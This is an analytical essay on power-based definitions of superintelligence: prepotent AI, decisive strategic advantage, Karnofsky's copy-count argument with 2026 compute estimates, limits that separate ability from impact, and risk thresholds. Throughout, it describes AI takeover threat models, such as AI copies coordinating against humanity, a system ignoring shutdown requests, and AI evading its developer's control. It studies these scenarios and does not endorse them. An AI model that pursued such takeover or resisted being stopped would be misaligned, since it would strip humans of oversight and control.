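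Raising the threshold would not fix this, because 60% growth might simply come from more copies. The definition needs a further condition, such as requiring that the effects result from thinking that no realistic number of human-level minds could have done in the same time. If AI cured most cancers within two years, deciding whether that took a superintelligence would mean judging whether a billion ordinary researchers working at high speed could have done it. Outcome definitions were supposed to avoid such questions about ability.

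A definition could also require that people could not have prevented the effects. The system would then have to be able to prevail over people who understood what it was doing and were trying to stop it. Practical irreversibility would not be enough, because nobody can undo electricity, yet people adopted it because they wanted it.

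## Definitions by the power to overrule humanity

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines a kind of AI that people could not stop. Critch and Krueger, both AI researchers, call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- *Impact*: the change would be at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
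- *Unstoppability*: no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try.

The impact condition is roughly Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. Changing the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it. A system would still be prepotent if people could get it to build its factories in the Sahara instead of in Europe but could not prevent it from building them.

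Unstoppability is a demanding condition because it assumes that people agree to stop the machine. Critch and Krueger mention the internet as a machine that has no owner and is hard to shut down by legitimate means. But people could switch it off if all of humanity wanted to, so it isn't prepotent. For the same reason, the definition excludes an AI boom that continues only because no company dares to stop before its rivals do. Humanity might lose control of its future through such rivalry, even though it could have stopped the boom at any time by agreeing to.

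Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence because a system could threaten human survival without most of the skills in Bostrom's definition. They suggest that any one of three capabilities might be enough: outperforming the world's top scientists and engineers combined, copying itself too fast for people to respond, or persuading nations to give up control of their resources. Copying might be enough for the same reason that a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal: it multiplies faster than the immune system can handle.

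Their definition of prepotent AI concerns what a system *would* do once deployed, whereas most definitions based on power concern what it *could* do. An extremely capable AI that shut down whenever anyone asked would not be prepotent, because people could stop anything it started, but an equally capable AI that ignored such requests might be. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* likewise notes that a harmful AI and a helpful one could have the same architecture and differ only in their goals.

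Prepotent AI also need not be a disaster. Critch and Krueger use a separate term, "misaligned prepotent AI", for systems whose deployment would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. But they expect that humans would not survive a prepotent system if nobody tries to make it safe, because people can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, atmospheres and food supplies.

### Decisive strategic advantage

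Bostrom calls power on this scale a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes this definition and treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. The AI that shuts down on request could therefore have a decisive strategic advantage without being prepotent.

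The two concepts also differ in that prepotence depends only on whether humans can stop a system, while world domination requires defeating rival AI systems too. Two rival AIs that are beyond human control but unable to defeat each other could both be prepotent, though neither could dominate the world. An AI that could destroy civilisation only by destroying itself would also be prepotent if it would actually do so, but it would never dominate the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

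*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives an even stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the system's opponents. A plan that would work only because nobody expected it might satisfy Bostrom's wording but would fail this definition.

Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control. They are the hacking, social manipulation, strategy and technology research mentioned earlier, plus improving its own intelligence and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so being the best hacker in the world would not be enough. Although these superpowers are abilities, an AI could lose one without changing if the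 rest of the world improved.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks whether AI systems could beat the combined forces of the world if they tried. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not misleading or subtly manipulating people. He puts off the question of why they would try, because he thinks anything able to end civilisation deserves attention whatever its aims.

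The usual argument is that a single system with Bostrom's superpowers could outthink everyone. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains without such a system, and instead imagines one that can do about as much intellectual work as a person working remotely from a computer. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the system takes 10^30 basic arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

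10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year is about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of running time, or 317 million copies running for a year each. If the training had taken only three months, the same computers could run about four times as many copies at once.

Karnofsky points out that several hundred million AI copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion, and would match it after four doublings. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so they could soon number in the billions.

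Karnofsky compares the AI copies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to worry about that population even if none of its members was cleverer than a good engineer on Earth, so by analogy no individual copy has to be a genius. If the argument works, quantity of thinking alone can satisfy a definition based on power.

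The argument also needs several other premises. Running a copy has to cost far less than training the system, or there will be few copies. Each copy has to be able to replace a skilled person across nearly all remote work, because adding copies would not supply an ability they all lack. The copies also have to protect their computers from people who want to switch them off. Karnofsky thinks a large population of copies would probably find a way to do this, but he presents it as a judgement rather than a proof.

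The argument depends most on the premise that AI systems would coordinate with each other against people. Karnofsky openly assumes they would do so "for some weird reason" and uses this to answer the objection that AI in the hands of many companies and governments would produce a balance of power. If all the AI systems are on the same side, he replies, only the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans matter. The reply is sound given that assumption, but without it, every AI system that stayed loyal to its owners would strengthen the defence.

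### Karnofsky's premises in 2026

Training has turned out to need much less computing than Karnofsky assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10^26 operations each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter replied that the largest models may have used more. Nobody has shown that any of these models can do everything a remote worker can. If one could, and running it still took 10^14 operations per second, the computing power used to train it could run about 32,000 copies for a year, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

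But a training run is no longer a good measure of how many copies a company could run, because leading companies have far more computing power than one run requires. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates the number directly by comparing how much text OpenAI's computers could generate in a day with the amount needed to do a person's daily work. In late 2025, OpenAI was running its models on computers equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 7 million "digital workers". The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. A cruder method, which assumes that a digital worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, gives about 100,000.

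Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power of five leading developers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's. Applying the same ratio of workers to chips gives the following rough totals:

| Computers | H100 equivalents | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, for running models, late 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million |
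| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 25 million |
| Five leading developers', end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 89 million |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 16 million | 233 million |

All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 would therefore have supported fewer workers than Karnofsky expected from a single training run. The five developers together probably used less than half of those chips. On 2025 hardware, a population like Karnofsky's would have required AI systems belonging to many competing owners to coordinate, not just the copies in one company's data centres. This obstacle may not last, since Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026.

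The premise that copies are cheap to run has also weakened. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve their systems mainly by having them do more computing on each task rather than training them longer. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so Karnofsky's 317 million copies would become about 3 million. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ, and would then not make the early profits that Karnofsky expects to pay for further copies.

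Ord also describes one way copies could become cheap again. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to produce the same results quickly, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way.

Forecasters still expect large populations of AI copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That would be as much thinking as 50 million copies could do at human speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of perhaps 100 million human equivalents once AGI arrives. These estimates differ so much from the brain-based figure of 100,000 that no one can infer from chip counts alone that a system meets a power definition.

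### What "could" depends on

A definition based on the power to overrule humanity has to state how likely success must be. If any chance of success were enough, a program that printed random text would qualify, because it might print a perfect plan. Requiring success to be more likely than not would exclude a system with a 5% chance of defeating humanity, though nobody would regard such a system as safe.

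The chance of success depends partly on the resources the system can use. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reader suggests that the United States had something close to a decisive strategic advantage while it alone had atomic bombs. Another reader doubts this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace replies that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, any small group would have found it hard to do so. A bomb is much more useful to someone who also has an air force. Similarly, an AI that could defeat humanity with a government's budget and staff might be harmless with only a chat window.

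Defences matter as much as resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on the same post that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared. He said he would be surprised if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. If he was right, a system's power in 2014 would have been a poor guide to its power a decade or two later.

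Other AI systems may be among the defenders. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that becoming superintelligent first would not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage, because slightly less intelligent AI systems might be able to resist the leader. By the estimates in the table, the other four developers together had about 2.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If all five had equally good models and only OpenAI's turned against people, the other developers' models could outnumber OpenAI's.

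The answer also depends on whether "the system" means one copy or all of them. One of Karnofsky's copies is about as capable as a competent office worker, but hundreds of millions of them might be able to conquer the world. Counting only one copy would understate the danger, since software is easy to copy, while counting every copy that anyone could ever run would make the definition too easy to meet. A reasonable compromise is to count the copies that the system or its operator could run on the computers available to them, though this number again depends on resources.

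A complete claim about power would therefore specify how many copies run, what resources they can use, whom they face, in which year, and how likely they are to win if they try. Critch and Krueger settle some of this by asking what would happen after deployment. This helps with Archive, the system locked in a safe, because whether it counts as prepotent no longer depends on its present confinement. But Archive might be prepotent if its owners connected it to the world's factories and not if they used it in a single laboratory, so the definition would still have to specify the kind of deployment.

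### Losing the power without changing

Suppose Picklock, the system that can only break into computers, must hold 40 of the world's 60 most important networks at once to dictate terms to governments. In 2030, it can seize ten networks an hour, and their owners take five hours to recover each one. Once seizures and recoveries balance, it holds about 10 × 5 = 50 networks, so it meets the definition.

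During the next year, the owners rehearse their response and cut the recovery time to one hour. Picklock can still seize ten networks an hour, but now it holds only about ten at a time. It no longer meets the definition, although its code has not changed. In 2032, its operator gets enough computers to run five times as many copies. Together they seize 50 networks an hour, hold about 50 at a time, and meet the definition again.

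| Year | Seized per hour | Hours to recover | Held at once | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| 2031 | 10 | 1 | 10 | No |
| 2032 | 50 | 1 | 50 | Yes |

This looks like a flaw if superintelligence is supposed to be a kind of intelligence, since a burglar does not become less intelligent when the neighbours buy better locks. A company would also be in an awkward position if what strangers had done to their own networks could determine whether its model counted as superintelligent.

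Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, though, needs the verdict to change. The world was safer from Picklock in 2031 than in 2030, and a definition that gave the same verdict every year would not reflect what the owners had achieved. It would also miss the renewed danger in 2032, when tests of a single copy would have found nothing new.

Fixing the date of the defences would make the verdict permanent, much as Genewein and colleagues fix the technology of their human experts at 2010. An examiner could then ask whether a system could have overruled the humanity of 2030, and Picklock would qualify in all three years. This would let examiners compare systems over time, but the results would gradually become less relevant. According to the entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A modern infantry division,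 for example, would pass the medieval version of the test, but no government treats one as a threat to humanity.

Better defences can change whether a system counts as prepotent only while people can still improve them. Critch and Krueger allow for a system that becomes prepotent after its release, and they count that moment as the deployment of a prepotent system because people lose control either way. From then on, humanity by definition cannot stop or reverse the transformation. An examiner who declares a system safe because of the defences of 2031 therefore has to check again before its operator buys more computers.

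### Groups of systems and human allies

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. A group of AI systems can therefore be prepotent even if its members compete and none of them is trying to take control. As an example of harm from competing programs, Critch and Krueger describe the "flash crash" of May 2010, when rival firms' trading algorithms interacted and set off a sudden fall in the US stock market. People recovered from that, but might not recover from a similar interaction among systems that ran most of the economy.

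Critch and Krueger expect groups of AI systems to be the normal case. Soon after someone learns to delegate important work to one powerful system, other people will want a share in it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own. A definition that covered only single systems could miss a loss of control caused by several systems together.

If the definition includes groups, a large enough one could qualify even though most of its members contributed nothing. If Picklock met the definition, so would Picklock together with every chess program in the world. It would be better to apply the term only to the smallest group that would still be unstoppable.

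Decisive strategic advantage is harder to apply to groups, because the definition describes a single agent that dominates everyone else. A thousand AI systems could count as one agent if they cooperated perfectly, but not if they fought each other, even if their fighting left people with no say in what happened. Karnofsky's argument covers only the cooperative case, since the AI copies he describes have to coordinate to win.

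Many forecasts involve both AI and a human faction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the first state or company to develop superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. This doctrine assumes that the operators can keep the system under control. According to the rival "extinction doctrine", they cannot, and humanity either dies out or is permanently disempowered, meaning it can no longer decide its own future.

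Under Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI that obeyed a conquering state would not be prepotent, because the state's leaders could stop it. Everyone else would be just as powerless as if the AI were alone. The definition could cover this case if its unstoppability condition applied only to people outside the group that controls the system. It would then describe the combined power of the AI and its controllers.

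It is harder to decide whether an AI that wins with human help has the power itself. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* argue about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. One objection is that the Spaniards benefited from disease and from taking leaders hostage. Another is that local rebels joined them, so far more than a few hundred people fought on their side. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have allies too, and that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side on strategy and ends up in charge.

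Kokotajlo's reply is convincing if the allies are replaceable. If the Spaniards could have found other rebels when the first ones refused, their ability to recruit was part of their own strength. But if they could have won only with one particular group's help, much of the power belonged to that group. By this standard, an AI that could win with whatever staff it managed to hire would meet a power definition by itself, while one that needed the backing of a particular nuclear-armed government would meet it only together with that government.

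## Whether greater ability brings greater effects

A system can, in principle, have great ability without having great effects. Archive, for example, outperforms every expert but sits in a safe. People disagree about how closely effects follow ability in practice. If greater ability always brought greater effects, as I. J. Good came close to assuming in his argument about the last invention, definitions based on ability and definitions based on consequences would pick out the same systems, and people could use whichever was easier to test.

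In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects can lag far behind its abilities. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound changes, but over decades, because people have to build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving, so they say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of the forecast.

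### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power matters rather than intelligence, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Humans had similar brains for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, engines or vaccines, and their power grew mainly because they accumulated tools and knowledge. AI is another tool, so an advance in AI often makes people more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with trained people who have their own software, whereas Genewein and colleagues don't let their experts use anything invented after 2010. A system could be far ahead of the experts in the DeepMind comparison but barely ahead of people using similar AI.

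Human history also gives some support to the view that greater ability brings greater effects. People took thousands of years to build up their knowledge, but a new AI model starts with much of what they wrote down. Chimpanzees live in the same world as libraries and factories but cannot use them. Power seems to require both accumulated knowledge and enough intelligence to use it.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. It would not under Legg and Hutter's definition, because their score averages over many environments, and a president's successes mostly come from one, in which other people carry out their orders.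 The same person would have no such advantage in a chemistry laboratory. But this also means that how much someone changes the world depends heavily on their position, which a test of intelligence does not measure.

Social position matters less to the effects of a whole population than to those of one person. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel notes that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build a global empire. Patel expects AI to have its effects similarly, through automated firms that outcompete other firms rather than through one system that outthinks everyone. If he is right, greater ability brings greater effects, but those effects depend on how firms organise many systems, and no single system has to cause a transformation by itself.

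### Adoption and the boldest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from ability to impact into four stages: developers invent a method, companies build products, early users try them, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early users make simple apps with it. Heavily personalised software might come in the last stage. A better model is an advance in the first stage, and every later stage has its own delays.

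Companies can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly, but many of those people may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Delays in the last stage can be much longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

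*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had surveyed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that institutions still mostly use decades-old statistics. The reply argues that language models have bypassed those institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows AI treating patients on its own authority.

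The AI Futures Project rests most of its argument on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model at once, and if that model speeds up AI research, a much more capable one may soon follow. The group expects superintelligent systems to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively.

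One bold adopter is enough to produce some effects, such as a new weapon or a cyberattack. But a country's output per worker depends on many firms, so the cautious ones hold down the average. Suppose all firms start out equally productive, and those employing a tenth of the workforce learn to get 50% more from each worker. If the rest gain nothing, national output per worker rises by only 5%.

### How one slow step limits the gain

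Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which eight go on reading, designing and analysing, and two on waiting to see how patients respond. An AI system that does the thinking a thousand times faster cuts the eight years to about three days, but the patients respond no faster than before. The project now takes just over two years, so it is about five times faster, not a thousand. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

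1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.8 and s = 1,000, this is 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008), or 4.98. Thinking a million times faster would bring the figure no higher than 5. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program.

| Share of the work done 1,000 times faster | Overall gain if the rest stays as slow | Overall gain if the rest becomes 10 times faster |
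|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 48 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 503 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow part to stay slow because it lies outside the AI, while the AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to shorten it. In the drug example, a system clever enough to design a trial with half the waiting time would make the project 9.9 times faster, which no increase in thinking speed alone could achieve.

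The formula also leaves out how many projects can run at once. If a company ran a hundred drug projects side by side, each five times faster than before, it would get five hundred times as many results per year as from one project at the old speed. But it would need enough laboratories, staff and patients for all hundred.

### The obstacles

Genewein and colleagues expect AI to become much more intelligent than humans, but they list limits that would apply to any intelligent system. Some have little bearing on everyday projects, such as the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and mathematical questions that no program can answer. Others would affect almost any attempt to change the world.

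Experiments can run only as fast as the physical processes they study. A simulation can replace an experiment only if it is accurate enough, which is difficult for living things, economies and the weather. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero mastered its games within hours by playing against itself. Developers had to expand road testing gradually because errors on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades.

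This is a good reply about learning, but a carmaker also has to convince other people that its cars are safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, the company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, however quickly they had learned to drive. It could drive fewer miles only if regulators accepted indirect evidence, such as simulations or the rate of minor crashes.

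Scarce materials are a separate constraint, since building things takes energy and equipment as well as time. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that AI will relieve its own shortages of computing power and energy by speeding up the design and production of better chips. Faster design is easy to believe, but production still needs a factory, which somebody has to build and equip. Robots might eventually do that work faster than people, but the first robots would have to come from existing factories.

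Some systems are also unpredictable because forecasters can't measure them precisely enough. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of human affairs contain a lot of error that no forecaster can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

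The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason to think the limit is the current human level. The best forecasts once came from professional pundits, then from talented "superforecasters", and then from teams of forecasters aided by algorithms that weight their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that human performance can improve, partly through AI itself. They disagree with their critics about how much better an AI could forecast than a good team with the available data and tools.

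A system that works may still have to wait for permission to be used, though the delay is sometimes useful. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A more capable system might earn approval sooner by making fewer mistakes, or it might persuade officials to relax the rules. But officials can't safely trust it until they can tell a reliable system from one that only seems reliable, and greater ability could make that harder.

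Finally, competitors with similar tools can cancel out each other's gains. Narayanan and Kapoor see this happening in legal services and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit can write ten times as many documents, neither is more likely to win and the judge has more to read. This argument applies only to gains made at a rival's expense. If two companies race to cure a disease, patients benefit whoever wins. The argument also depends on the tools staying similar, whereas Amadori and colleagues describe a view in which AI that improves AI makes even a small lead insurmountable.

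Obstacles to progress can grow as well as shrink. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's contribution to research and the rising effort that further progress requires. Suppose research effort triples every year. If each advance requires twice as much effort as a year earlier, advances will come about 58 times as often after ten years. If each requires four times as much, they will come only about 6% as often. Genewein and colleagues warn that the difference between such growth rates is hard to measure early on. They also say that their list of limits does not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

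### Output and productivity in 2026

The US economy is the clearest recent case of effects lagging behind ability. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, found that the construction had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of what they buy for it. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

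These numbers are far below a growth threshold of 30% a year, but they measure spending, not what AI can do. The 0.3% would be the same even if the finished data centres produced nothing useful. Productivity, the amount produced per hour of work, is better evidence. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists also find little effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably comes from factors that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for either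 working hours or how intensively firms use their existing resources.

In the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), Furman predicts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. After ten years, the extra percentage point would make output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is valuable but not another industrial revolution. Furman guesses that about a tenth of firms have learned to get large gains from AI. Some others are less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it. He expects those firms to recover, and thinks AI would keep raising productivity even if the models stopped improving.

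All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it does not refute their critics, who also expect many organisations to be slow. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Ability had much faster effects in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies aim to finish moving their own systems to those standards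 in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US federal bodies responded to the findings with a warning on December 2 but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

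The companies have announced no attack that uses the weaknesses, and they are keeping their methods secret. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. The effects so far are therefore changes of plan to prevent something worse. These might count for almost nothing under an outcome definition, but a power definition would cover what someone with the findings could do, which may be much more than anyone has done.

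Similar findings earlier in the year had much less effect. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings required more urgent action because they concerned cryptography that people already relied on. How much a discovery matters therefore depends on what people have built as well as on the ability of the system that made it.

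### What separates the two cases

The search for a cryptographic weakness happens entirely on computers, without patients, factories or road tests, so AI can speed up nearly all of it. The result can also be easy to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results are harder to check. A computer can verify the proof of a theorem, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem correctly expresses the intended claim.

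An attacker can also use the discovery without anyone else adopting it, but a defender needs banks, hospitals and equipment makers all to replace the weak cryptography while keeping their systems working with each other. The discovery can therefore give an attacker power almost at once but take years to produce an effective defence.

Genewein and colleagues mention other recent achievements that can be sorted this way. AI helped translate Bun, a programming tool with about 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in under two weeks. An AI system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. Teams of AI agents have proposed new uses for existing drugs.

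| Task | Done wholly on computers? | Cheap to check? | Who has to adopt the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking weak cryptography | Yes | Yes, if the attack is complete | Nobody |
| Moving Bun to another language | Yes | Mostly, by running tests | Its developers |
| Repairing flaws in Linux | Yes | Partly | Its maintainers, then its users |
| Finding new uses for drugs | No | No | Regulators and doctors |
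| Raising national productivity | No | No | Many firms |

Ability predicts effects well near the top of the table but poorly near the bottom. Picklock belongs in the top row because it works entirely on computers, learns at once whether a break-in has succeeded, and needs no consent from its victims. Many beneficial uses of AI, however, need the people who would benefit to cooperate. A system may therefore already be able to do serious damage even though the economy shows little sign of it.

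The pattern has exceptions. An AI-generated proof in pure mathematics is digital and can be easy to check, but it may change nothing outside mathematics until someone finds a use for it. Attacks can also fail to give lasting control, as Picklock's did once the networks' owners learned to recover faster.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Efforts to replace weak cryptography will soon provide a test. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the best AI in the world and control their own systems, so they could finish by mid-2027 under either account. Banks and hospitals with access to similar AI would be a more informative test. If they finished almost as quickly, that would suggest that ability can overcome institutional obstacles. If they took many years despite having the tools and a government warning, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

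Forecasting is another good test, because both sides could agree on the questions in advance. Researchers could ask an AI system and trained teams of people using simple software to predict the same elections and wars for several years. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong if the AI did much better. Close results would show only that forecasting has little room for improvement, which the AI Futures Project already considers possible.

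Productivity figures will take longer to interpret. Productivity growth well above Furman's 2.5% for several years would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's account, especially if it extended to medicine and construction, where people do physical work under strict rules. The account would look much stronger if models kept improving for another decade while productivity grew no faster than it did after electricity or the internet.

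AI that greatly speeds up AI research would provide the most revealing evidence, because the two sides expect different results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that trials, factory construction and officials' decisions would still delay the resulting systems' effects. The AI Futures Project expects those delays to shrink too, with drugs needing fewer trials, factories going up in months, and governments changing their rules sooner. If the AI Futures Project is right, test scores would predict a system's effects much better, and definitions based on ability and on outcomes would begin to cover the same systems.

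## How the definitions change an estimate of risk

Risk analysts usually start with a harm they want to prevent, trace the ways it could happen, and list the abilities and circumstances each way requires. They then set a threshold for the abilities and gather evidence on whether a model has reached it.

Suppose an analyst wants to prevent a month-long blackout in a large city. Criminals might cause one by using an AI model to break into the computers that control the power grid. They would need a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, a way around the model's safeguards, and a route from the grid company's office network to its equipment. The defenders would also have to react too slowly to stop them. Of these conditions, only the first depends on the model's ability. A high average score across every exam would be poor evidence that a model can find such flaws. Picklock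 has this ability in full, even though it can do nothing except break into computers.

The method can miss ways of causing harm that the analyst doesn't think of. For example, the analyst might not consider that a model could talk a technician into shutting down the grid, and so would not test for it. Broad tests of ability partly address this, because they can reveal an unexpected skill that the analyst then connects to a harm.

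### How much harm counts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, identifies those abilities by whether they could lead to "severe harm". The 2025 version defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the state's governor signed in September 2025, sets a much lower bar. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

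- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Four invented incidents show how the two definitions of harm differ:

| Incident | Severe harm (OpenAI)? | Enough harm for SB 53? |
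|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack destroys $5 billion of property | No | Yes |
| One AI-assisted poisoning kills 200 people | No | Yes |
| 300 separate attacks kill ten people each | Yes, if counted together | No |
| An AI takes over a government without hurting anyone or damaging property | No | No |

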